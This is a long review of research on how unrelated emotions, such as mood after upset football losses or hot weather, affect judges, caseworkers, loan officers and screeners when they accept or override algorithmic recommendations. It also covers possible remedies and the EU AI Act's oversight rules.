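The best field evidence that unrelated emotions affect professionals comes from Louisiana, where people schedule weddings around Louisiana State University (LSU) football games. In *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, Eren and Mocan (2018) examined 9,234 sentences that 209 judges gave to first-time juvenile offenders during the football seasons from 1996 to 2012. They used bookmakers' predictions to identify upset losses, which are games LSU lost despite being favoured by at least four points. Given the prediction, a game's result is close to random, so young people sentenced after an upset loss should have resembled those sentenced in other weeks.

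In the working week after an upset loss by LSU, sentences were 32 days longer on average (95% confidence interval of about 6 to 58 days), an increase of 6%. Unexpected wins, and losses in games that bookmakers had expected to be close, made no clear difference. Upset losses by five other well-known college teams had no effect, and neither did LSU's result the following weekend. Judges with a bachelor's degree from LSU added 72 days and other judges added 11, which fits the idea that attachment to the team caused the effect, but the difference is only borderline significant (p ≈ 0.05, calculated from the published standard errors).

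Upset losses had no clear effect on whether judges sent young people into custody or put them on probation. The estimated change was a fall of 0.3 percentage points (95% interval roughly −3.8 to +3.2). This result may be more relevant to the screener than the increase in sentence length, because accepting or overriding an alarm is also a choice between two options, which emotion can change only in close cases.

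The study covers many cases but only 14 upset losses, so a few unusual weeks could have strongly affected the result. Eren and Mocan found that the effect remained when they left out any one judge. Leaving out one game at a time would be a more demanding check. Their data also exclude cases that judges dismissed, about a fifth of the total. The study would underestimate the effect on sentences if judges dismissed fewer weak cases after an upset loss, and overestimate it if they dismissed more.

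How long the effect lasted is also unclear. Eren and Mocan conclude that it persisted for the whole working week and then disappeared. If the judges' emotions had faded as quickly as emotions do in the laboratory, sentences should have increased most on Monday. The estimated increase was about 18 days on Monday and 34 for the rest of the week, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Colleagues and family may also have reminded judges of the loss all week.

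Black defendants received 43 extra days after an upset loss and white defendants 5, a difference that was significant only at the 10% level. If the difference is real, an emotion can have a small effect on decisions on average but a much larger effect on decisions about some people.

Eren and Mocan have made their data public, but no independent team seems to have published a reanalysis. *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning* (Chen and Loecher, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication and covers 1.5 million decisions over three decades. US immigration judges granted asylum 1.4 percentage points more often the day after their city's professional football team won than the day after it lost. Federal district judges were 0.6 percentage points less likely to impose a prison sentence after a win, though only judges working in the state where they were born showed this effect.

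These are yes-or-no decisions, so the results suggest that incidental emotion can change some of them, but the effects are much too small for most experiments to detect. If fear raised screeners' override rate from 30% to 31.4%, an experiment with one decision per person would need about 17,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

### Hot days and asylum decisions

Research on the weather shows how easily such effects can disappear. Heyes and Saberian (2019) reported in *Temperature and Decisions* that US immigration judges were less likely to grant asylum on hot days, even though they worked in air conditioning. For every 10°F rise in temperature, decisions in favour of the applicant fell by 6.55%, or about one percentage point. Heyes and Saberian linked this to earlier findings that temperature affects mood and attitudes to risk.

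Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found serious errors in the data. The dataset matched the court in Arlington, Virginia, with the weather in Arlington, Texas, and used Greenwich time for every court's daytime temperatures. It also counted cases that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned as refusals by judges. Spamann corrected the errors, then extended the period covered from under five years to thirty.

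| Data | Cases | Change in grants per 10°F (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–2004 | 206,924 | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Places and times of weather corrected | 202,963 | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
| All corrections, judges' decisions only | 138,938 | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
| Extended to 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

In the longer period, the estimate has the opposite sign, and the interval excludes an effect as large as the original one in either direction. Grant rates differ far more between individual judges. After adjusting for the kinds of cases they heard, the gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles was over 20 percentage points.

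In their reply, Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, accepted some of the corrections but reported an effect of similar size. They obtained it by leaving out Chinese applicants, about a quarter of the cases, arguing that a special law had left judges less discretion over them. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, sided with Spamann. He found that judges' rates of granting asylum varied as much for Chinese applicants as for others, which suggests that judges had just as much discretion over them. He also found that a second result in the original paper, that California granted parole less often on hot days, did not hold up in the following four years. He concluded that the only viable explanation was some form of filtering, in which researchers or journals select the analyses that produce an effect.

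Results from other courts are mixed. Evans and Siminski (2020), in *The Effect of Outside Temperature on Criminal Court Sentencing Decisions*, applied similar methods to 2.8 million criminal cases in New South Wales and found mostly precise estimates of zero. But Roodman mentions a study of Texas in which judges dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences on very hot days. Craigie, Taraz and Zapryanova (2023), in *Temperature and convictions*, found more convictions on hot days in India, but could not tell whether the heat had affected judges or changed how witnesses, defendants and prosecutors behaved.

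Chen and Loecher report that bad weather had the opposite effect to a football win, but Spamann found no convincing evidence that any kind of weather affected asylum decisions over much the same period. The two analyses may have used different measures of weather. Until someone reconciles the findings, the effect of football on asylum decisions also needs independent confirmation.

Even a reliable effect of temperature would not be clear evidence about emotion, because heat can make people tired or disrupt their sleep as well as make them irritable. None of these court studies measured how judges felt.

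### Sunshine and loans

Cortés, Duchin and Sosyura (2016), in *Clouded Judgment*, used local sunshine to estimate loan officers' moods, assuming, as in Schwarz and Clore's weather study, that sunshine improves mood. They found that officers approved more applications when sunshine suggested a good mood and fewer when it suggested a bad one, and that bad moods had the larger effect. According to a KNKX radio report, *UW researchers: unexpected sunshine leads to more mortgage loan approvals* (2016), the team set aside applicants who were almost certain to be accepted or refused and concentrated on those who required a judgement call. This fits the argument that emotion mostly affects close decisions.

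The effects were stronger when decisions required more discretion and when the review was less automated. This is the closest that research on unrelated events has come to the question of automated recommendations, and it suggests that automation may limit the influence of mood. But it doesn't show that officers became more willing to accept a computer's recommendation. If software approves most applications on its own, an officer's mood can't affect those approvals, but it could still affect every recommendation the officer reviews. Lenders may also automate the simplest loans, where mood would have had little effect anyway.

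To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know what the software recommended for each loan and whether the officer agreed. They would also have to rule out changes in the applicants. For example, if sunny weather affects who applies, approvals could rise without any change in the officers' judgement.

### When judges and child-welfare workers override an algorithm

Records of overrides show what the system recommended and what the supervisor did, but not whether the supervisor had just received good or bad news.

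*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. When the tool predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it marks the report for mandatory investigation, which a worker can override only with a manager's approval.

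A software fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare what workers saw with what the tool should have shown. Workers overrode the tool and did not investigate 34% of all reports marked as mandatory, compared with 43% of those it should not have marked. They could therefore detect some of the false alarms, even though overriding one took extra effort, but they still followed more than half of them.

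Workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Their choices seem to have been sensible, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest it helped that workers could still see the county's records and had learned to do the job without the tool.

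A "wrong" score here is one the tool miscalculated, which isn't the same as a wrong judgement about the child. The tool predicts only some risks, and a worker may have good reason to override a correctly calculated score after hearing the caller. A manager also has to approve some overrides, so a drop in overrides on a particular day could mean that workers were less willing to request approval or that managers were less willing to give it.

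Most judges seem to use their power to override poorly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges in one US city saw a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant between October 2016 and March 2020. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

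Accuracy is hard to measure here because a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to account for these missing outcomes. Airports have the same problem with bags that nobody searches.

Most of these judges resemble supervisor A from the earlier example, so an emotion that made them override more often would add to their errors. The minority who did better than the algorithm resemble supervisor B and would do worse if they overrode less often.

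A judge can agree with an algorithm without relying on it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes judges who selectively cited risk scores in pretrial hearings to justify punitive measures. A judge who had already decided to detain someone and then cited a high score would appear in the records to have accepted the recommendation. If anger made such a judge harsher, the judge would agree with more recommendations to detain while paying no more attention to the algorithm than before.

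Recommendations can also change decisions by protecting people from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some bail cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to the algorithm if something went wrong. Fear of blame is an integral emotion, so a rise in acceptance after a frightening event at work might reflect fear of blame rather than an unrelated fear.

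Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) come closest to the missing kind of study. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, they compared judges' use of an algorithm with the dates of elections. Just before a competitive election, judges seeking another term were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Researchers can therefore use dated records to detect a temporary change in how people respond to recommendations. But voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, so any anxiety an election causes is at least partly about the decision itself.

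### The USS Vincennes

The best-known case of fear and automation in a control room is that of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, but crew members in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship and identified it as an Iranian F-14 fighter.

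The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted what they saw accordingly. They had good reason to be afraid, because the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats and a missile attack on another American ship, the USS Stark, had killed 37 sailors in the same region a year earlier. The captain had only a few minutes to decide.

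The captain relied largely on what his crew told him, and their reports about the aircraft's altitude contradicted what Aegis correctly showed. This makes the case partly one of human advice, although people sometimes cite it as an example of excessive trust in machines. Aegis also supplied data, not a recommendation that the aircraft was harmless, so the captain had no all-clear to override.

The fear of the gunboats was integral to the decision about the aircraft. The crew feared an attack on the ship, and the captain had to decide whether the aircraft was about to attack it. The gunfight also gave him a real reason to think a hostile aircraft more likely. By a rough test, an emotion is incidental if someone would feel the same while doing a different task, and a cook below deck might have been just as frightened. But the test fails here because everyone on the ship shared the stakes of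 the decision. The case therefore cannot show how an unrelated fear, such as fear for a sick child at home, would have affected the captain's decision.

A single disaster is limited evidence, even about integral fear. Fear may have made an attack seem more likely, or it may have stopped the crew from checking the altitude again. Expectation and time pressure might have caused the same mistake in a calm crew. Investigators would need records of many similar encounters, including those that ended without anyone firing, to separate these explanations.

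### Joining override logs to local events

Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence by matching a log of overrides with unrelated local events. The log would have to record who made each decision and when, whether the system had given an alarm or an all-clear, and whether the person saw this before deciding. Upset losses by local sports teams would be suitable events because nobody can plan around them. The researchers could compare each supervisor's decisions after an upset loss with that supervisor's decisions after a win that bookmakers had expected.

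The number of events matters more than the number of decisions. Suppose a log covers 14 upset losses and 108 expected wins, as in the Louisiana data, and supervisors normally override 30% of recommendations. Suppose also that changes in staffing or cases make the office's underlying override rate vary from week to week, with a standard deviation of three percentage points. With 56 decisions a week, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a 5.4-point change in the override rate. With 500 a week, it would have the same chance of detecting a 2.9-point change, but even an unlimited number of decisions would reduce this only to 2.4 points.

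If only a third of supervisors cared about the team, a five-point effect on them would change the office's average by just 1.7 points, too little for the study to detect. It would help to compare fans with their colleagues:

effect = (fans' override rate after upset losses − fans' rate after expected wins) − (the same difference for their colleagues)

If new guidance made everyone override more one week, the change would appear in both differences and cancel out. With 500 decisions a week, this comparison could detect an effect of about 3.5 points on fans. Researchers would have to identify the fans beforehand, perhaps by where they went to university.

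Researchers should also calculate the effect separately for alarms and all-clears, which would help show whether a team's loss changed fans' trust in the system or their sense of danger.

The most serious problem is that the event that affects supervisors' emotions might also change the cases they receive. Eren and Mocan cite research showing that upset losses in professional football increase violence by men against their wives and girlfriends by around 10%. In the Louisiana juvenile courts, an average of 58 days passed between the first hearing on a petition and the sentence, so the offences usually came well before the game. Bail courts and child-abuse hotlines handle cases much sooner, so they may receive more serious cases after an upset loss, and a change in overrides could be the right response. Comparing fans with their colleagues helps only if both groups receive similar cases, ideally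 at random. Researchers could also check whether the average risk score rises after a loss. This is less of a problem in airport screening, because a football result is unlikely to change how many passengers carry weapons, although travelling supporters may make the queues longer.

A second problem is timing. Spamann noticed that immigration judges sometimes decide a case in writing after the hearing, and can then choose the day they complete it. If an upset judge puts off the hardest cases, that day's decisions will look different even if the judge's standards have not changed. Spamann therefore used the hearing date, which courts set long in advance. Similarly, a study of overrides should use the cases assigned to a supervisor that day, including any the supervisor postponed.

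An upset football loss can also affect people in ways other than emotion. Fans may drink more or sleep less, and those who feel worst may miss work. Attendance records would help account for the absences, but even a brief mood questionnaire could not fully separate the effects of a bad mood from those of a hangover.

Researchers would also have many events to choose from. *In the mood for a loan*, a conference paper on mortgage decisions, used the Super Bowl, results of the television contest *American Idol* and the days around major holidays as signs of loan officers' mood. Researchers who tried dozens of events and several types of override would almost certainly find a significant result by chance. Given what happened with the research on temperature, researchers should publish their choice of event and analysis before opening the log. They should also test events that ought to have no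 effect, such as next week's game or an upset loss by a team from another state.

Most logs would show a change in how often people override recommendations more clearly than a change in how well they tell good recommendations from bad ones, because nobody knows which recommendations were right. Airports can partly solve this problem. Some already test screeners by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, and an automated all-clear on one of these images would certainly be wrong. If screeners accepted more of these false all-clears after their favorite sports team lost, that would be direct evidence that an unrelated emotion leads people to let more errors through.

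Such a study would test anger and low mood better than fear. Most public events that would frighten a screener, such as an attack on another airport, are also reasons to search more bags. A child's illness would frighten a screener without being a reason to search more bags, but employers rarely keep usable records of family emergencies, and the most frightened parents would probably leave work.

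## Whether training, procedure or design can correct for it

A remedy should help supervisors accept right recommendations and override wrong ones. Making them accept more of both would help supervisor A from the earlier example but harm B, who is more discerning. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a paper on AI assistants that respond to a user's level of trust, hypothesizes that explanations for people with low trust will reduce under-reliance more than they increase over-reliance. Remedies for the effects of unrelated emotions can be judged by the same standard.

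No study seems to have shown that a remedy meets this standard when the supervisor is upset about something unrelated. Some remedies have reduced calm people's mistakes with automated aids, and others have weakened the effect of emotion on decisions made without a machine. Only one experiment appears to have combined an induced emotion, a remedy and a machine's advice.

### Telling angry people to stay neutral

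In a 2025 online experiment reported in *Can AI Regulate Your Emotions?*, Lammert made every participant angry before an AI advised them. Lammert randomly assigned participants to six conditions. In three, they first read an instruction to stay neutral and approach the experiment objectively and analytically. After the anger induction, everyone received advice with one of two explanations or with none. One explanation listed the three features that had most influenced the advice. The other was a reminder that emotions might have affected the participant's own choice.

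In her dissertation's summary of the experiment, Lammert reports that participants relied more on the advice if they had read the instruction, and also if they received either explanation. Reliance seemed to be higher with both an explanation and the instruction than with an explanation alone. The summary gives no sample size, effect size or test result, so readers can't tell from it how strong these differences are.

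Schütze, Richter and Wrede, who co-authored earlier studies with Lammert, describe the result differently. Their 2025 paper, *Emotion-sensitive Explanation Model*, reports that the instruction affected participants' emotions but had no significant effect on their decisions. Both accounts could be right if reliance rose by too little to be statistically significant.

Even a large rise in reliance would not show that participants had become better at telling good advice from bad. They chose between lotteries, so the AI's advice could suit someone badly but could seldom be plainly wrong in the way a false all-clear is. Lammert measured trust, understanding and the weight of advice, but not whether participants could tell good advice from bad.

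The experiment also had no calm group, so it can't show that anger had reduced reliance or that the instruction brought it back to normal. An instruction to be objective might make a computer's advice look like the objective choice, which would increase reliance among calm people too. A better test would give the instruction to both calm and angry people and include some advice that is plainly wrong.

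An instruction meant to weaken the emotion itself could in principle work under any of the explanations of how emotion affects supervisors. It could, for example, ask people to reappraise, which means changing a feeling by thinking differently about the situation. *Managing Anger* (2026), a preregistered study with 1,208 participants, tested an AI that helps people reappraise anger at work. It measured how angry people felt, but not whether calmer people make better use of a machine's recommendations.

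### Naming the cause, or waiting

Schwarz and Clore's experiments suggest that people stop treating a bad mood as evidence once they notice its irrelevant cause. A screener might judge the aid more fairly if first asked whether anything outside work is on their mind. The question might also reduce self-doubt, if the screener has mistaken fear for a sign that they can't read the image. But the people in those experiments were judging their own lives, and nobody seems to have tested this with automated recommendations.

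Naming the cause of an emotion may also help least when the emotion is strongest. A parent whose child is in hospital already knows why they are afraid. If they are skipping checks because they can't stop thinking about the hospital, reminding them of it could make them skip more.

Waiting would help whichever explanation is right, provided that the emotion fades before the person decides. Feelings from film clips mostly fade within minutes, but judges in Louisiana seem to have given longer sentences for a week after a football loss. A ten-minute break is unlikely to end a parent's fear. The employer could instead move the screener to another task for the day, which avoids the problem without correcting it.

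A pause within each decision has the narrower purpose of preventing skipped checks. In the earlier example, a badly frightened screener with five seconds for each bag saw only one view. Ten seconds would allow two, as many as the calm screener saw. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). It recommends giving people enough time to review each decision. Extra time does not guarantee extra checking, though, because a frightened screener might spend it worrying.

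### Accountability and warnings about errors

People are accountable when they expect to explain their decisions to someone else. Lerner, Goldberg and Tetlock (1998), in *Sober Second Thought*, tested whether this weakens the effect of unrelated anger. Participants watched a film clip that made them angry or a neutral one, then judged fictional cases of negligence. Some expected to justify their judgements in an interview, while others stayed anonymous. Anger made the anonymous participants more punitive. Those who expected an interview felt just as angry, but their anger had less influence on the punishments they chose.

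This is better evidence than Lammert's that a procedure can correct for an incidental emotion, because the experiment included people who were not angry. It also suggests that a remedy can work without making people calmer. But the participants had no adviser, so the experiment shows only that accountability can stop unrelated anger from influencing judgements of blame.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested how accountability affects people's use of an automated aid, but they didn't induce an emotion. In a simulated flight task, people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This suggests that accountability makes people check more. However, both errors are forms of over-reliance, so accountability could still have increased under-reliance.

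Evidence from professionals is less encouraging. In Mosier and colleagues' 1998 study of airline pilots, making pilots accountable had no clear effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough either. *Check the Box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some read general information about the system, some read a warning that it could make mistakes, and others read a reminder that the decision was their responsibility. The warning led people to check the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the reminder did not. People who checked more also selected better-suited applicants, although this correlation doesn't prove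 that the warning improved their choices. The experiment did not induce emotion. If a bad mood has already made a screener distrust the system, a warning might increase under-reliance.

The effect of accountability may also depend on what people think their employer wants. EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, who tended to put their company's interests before fairness. It also describes Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which staff issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, partly because managers had set volume targets. A screener who expects complaints about the queue might respond to accountability by accepting more all-clears.

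Fear of blame can have a similar effect. The EDPS warns that people may avoid overriding a system in case its recommendation turns out to be right. An anxious screener who already doubts their own judgement may be especially reluctant to override it. Employers could reduce this fear by asking screeners how they reached a decision, whether or not it proved correct.

### Recording a judgement first

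Requiring supervisors to record a judgement before they see the recommendation makes checks harder to skip, because they must look at the evidence at least once. Schütze and colleagues list this requirement among the "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people think before they accept an answer. Others slow the decision down or show the AI's answer only on request. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that such features reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. Their study did not induce emotion in participants.

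The experiments on anxiety and human advice suggest that recording a judgement before seeing the advice has limits as a remedy. In most of them, anxiety led participants to give advice more weight even though they had already recorded an estimate. If those results are sound, a recorded judgement doesn't protect people from self-doubt that begins afterwards. It would not help against an exaggerated sense of danger either. A screener who is already frightened would record that the bag needs searching, and might feel committed to that answer after seeing the all-clear.

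Recording people's own judgement before they see the recommendation would still help employers measure reliance. EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That figure doesn't show how often they deferred to the system, because they might have reached the same conclusion themselves. Recording a judgement first takes time, and EDPS suggests asking for one in tasks that are not time-sensitive. An airport could ask screeners to do this for a random sample of bags.

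### A second reviewer

A second reviewer could compensate for the effect of emotion on a single supervisor, whatever its mechanism. The benefit depends on how their disagreements are resolved. Suppose a distracted supervisor B checks half of 100 recommendations and accepts the rest, as in the earlier example, while a calm colleague with B's usual discernment checks all 100. The table assumes that the two make mistakes independently.

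| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations overridden | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distracted supervisor alone | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Calm colleague alone | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Both, and either can override | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Both, and an override needs two votes | 13.6 | 0.1 | 13.7 |

If both reviewers must agree to an override, the second reviewer achieves almost nothing. If either can override, the pair makes about as many errors as the calm colleague would alone, with twice the labour. The pair does accept fewer wrong recommendations, which may justify the extra labour when a wrong all-clear could let a weapon onto an aircraft.

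Two reviewers are unlikely to err independently, because a hard image is hard for everyone and both see the same recommendation from the aid. A shared event, such as a football loss, could also upset both at once. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that crews of two were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an aid had failed to report, and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. This study did not induce an emotion either.

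EDPS distinguishes two ways of organising the review: one person decides and another checks that decision, or both decide separately without knowing each other's answers. Separate decisions suit an anxious supervisor better, because someone who doubts their own judgement might defer to a colleague as readily as to the aid.

### Systems that read the supervisor's emotions

Another approach is a system that detects the user's emotion and adapts to it. Schütze and colleagues propose one that uses the virtual robot Floka, the adviser in Thommes and colleagues' experiment. It gives the reasons for its recommendation one at a time, while a camera and a smartwatch monitor the user's face and heart rate. If it detects a change, it asks whether the user sees a problem with the explanation. It can then rephrase the explanation, or show what it would recommend without a feature that the user objects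 to, such as gender. The aim is a well-informed decision, whether or not the user agrees with the system. The researchers had not yet evaluated it when they published the proposal.

Sensors may not detect emotions reliably enough for this. Lammert reports that in the second of the lottery studies by Schütze's team, heart rate rose more in the anxious group than in the happy one, but facial recognition software detected no difference between them. The heart rate result is a difference between group averages, so it doesn't show that a smartwatch can tell whether a particular person is anxious. Heart rate also rises with physical effort, such as when a screener lifts a heavy suitcase.

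The proposed system seems better suited to reactions to an explanation than to unrelated emotions, although Schütze and colleagues intend it to address both. It detects readings that differ from the recent average by more than 2.5 standard deviations, within a window of half a second. A screener who arrives frightened and stays frightened may show no such change. If readings were normally distributed, about one in 80 would cross the threshold by chance, or about seven false detections a minute at ten readings a second.

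Detection errors matter more when strong emotions are rare. Suppose a screener is badly upset in one shift out of 50, and a detector recognises 80% of those shifts but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 shifts, it would flag 16 correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 14% of its warnings would be correct.

Even if an emotion detector gives a correct warning, designers still have to decide how the system should respond. Thommes and colleagues found that people with high arousal took more advice when it came with a short explanation, so offering them one could increase over-reliance. EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. People also have to decide whether to trust the detector. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) tested a game that offered hints in response to players' facial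 expressions. Explaining how the game read their faces affected players' trust in the accuracy of the trigger but not in the quality of the hints.

Airports could monitor screeners' performance instead of their emotions, using the fictional weapons that some airports already insert into X-ray images. EDPS recommends this technique to keep screeners attentive, partly because it gives them immediate feedback. Suppose a screener usually misses 10% of these weapons but misses 30% when badly upset. If software inserted 20 in a shift and flagged anyone who missed at least five, it would flag 76% of the upset screeners and 4% of the others. This would detect poor performance from any cause, including tiredness. But for someone who screens 200 bags a day, 20 images would be one bag in ten. If the software inserted only five and flagged anyone who missed at least two, it would flag 47% of upset screeners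 and 8% of the others.

Monitoring performance is also less intrusive than monitoring emotions. A record of a screener's heart rate and facial expressions could reveal a family crisis or an illness to an employer, who might use that information in decisions about pay or promotion. Screeners who expected this would have reason to hide their feelings, which would make the detector less accurate. The monitoring might also make them anxious, and this anxiety would come from the work itself.

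### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and remain aware of automation bias. The article doesn't mention their emotional state. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

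The EDPS paper, which does not offer a legal interpretation, covers working conditions in more detail. It says effective oversight requires the means to intervene, enough information, real authority to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. It also warns that people may not be in the "appropriate psychological or cognitive state" to take control in a sudden emergency, and gives the example of a safety driver who was watching television on her phone when a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The paper also discusses the lack of mental health support for content moderators, but their distress comes from the material they review, so it is integral to the task.

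The AI Act does more to restrict emotion detection than to address emotion itself. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission interprets this exception narrowly in its guidelines, which may make it hard for an airport to argue that screening qualifies as a safety reason. The Act does not treat fatigue as an emotion, so a camera that detects drowsiness is easier to justify than one that detects fear.

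An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Airport security equipment has its own legislation, so Article 14 will not apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it sets technical rules for AI in such equipment.
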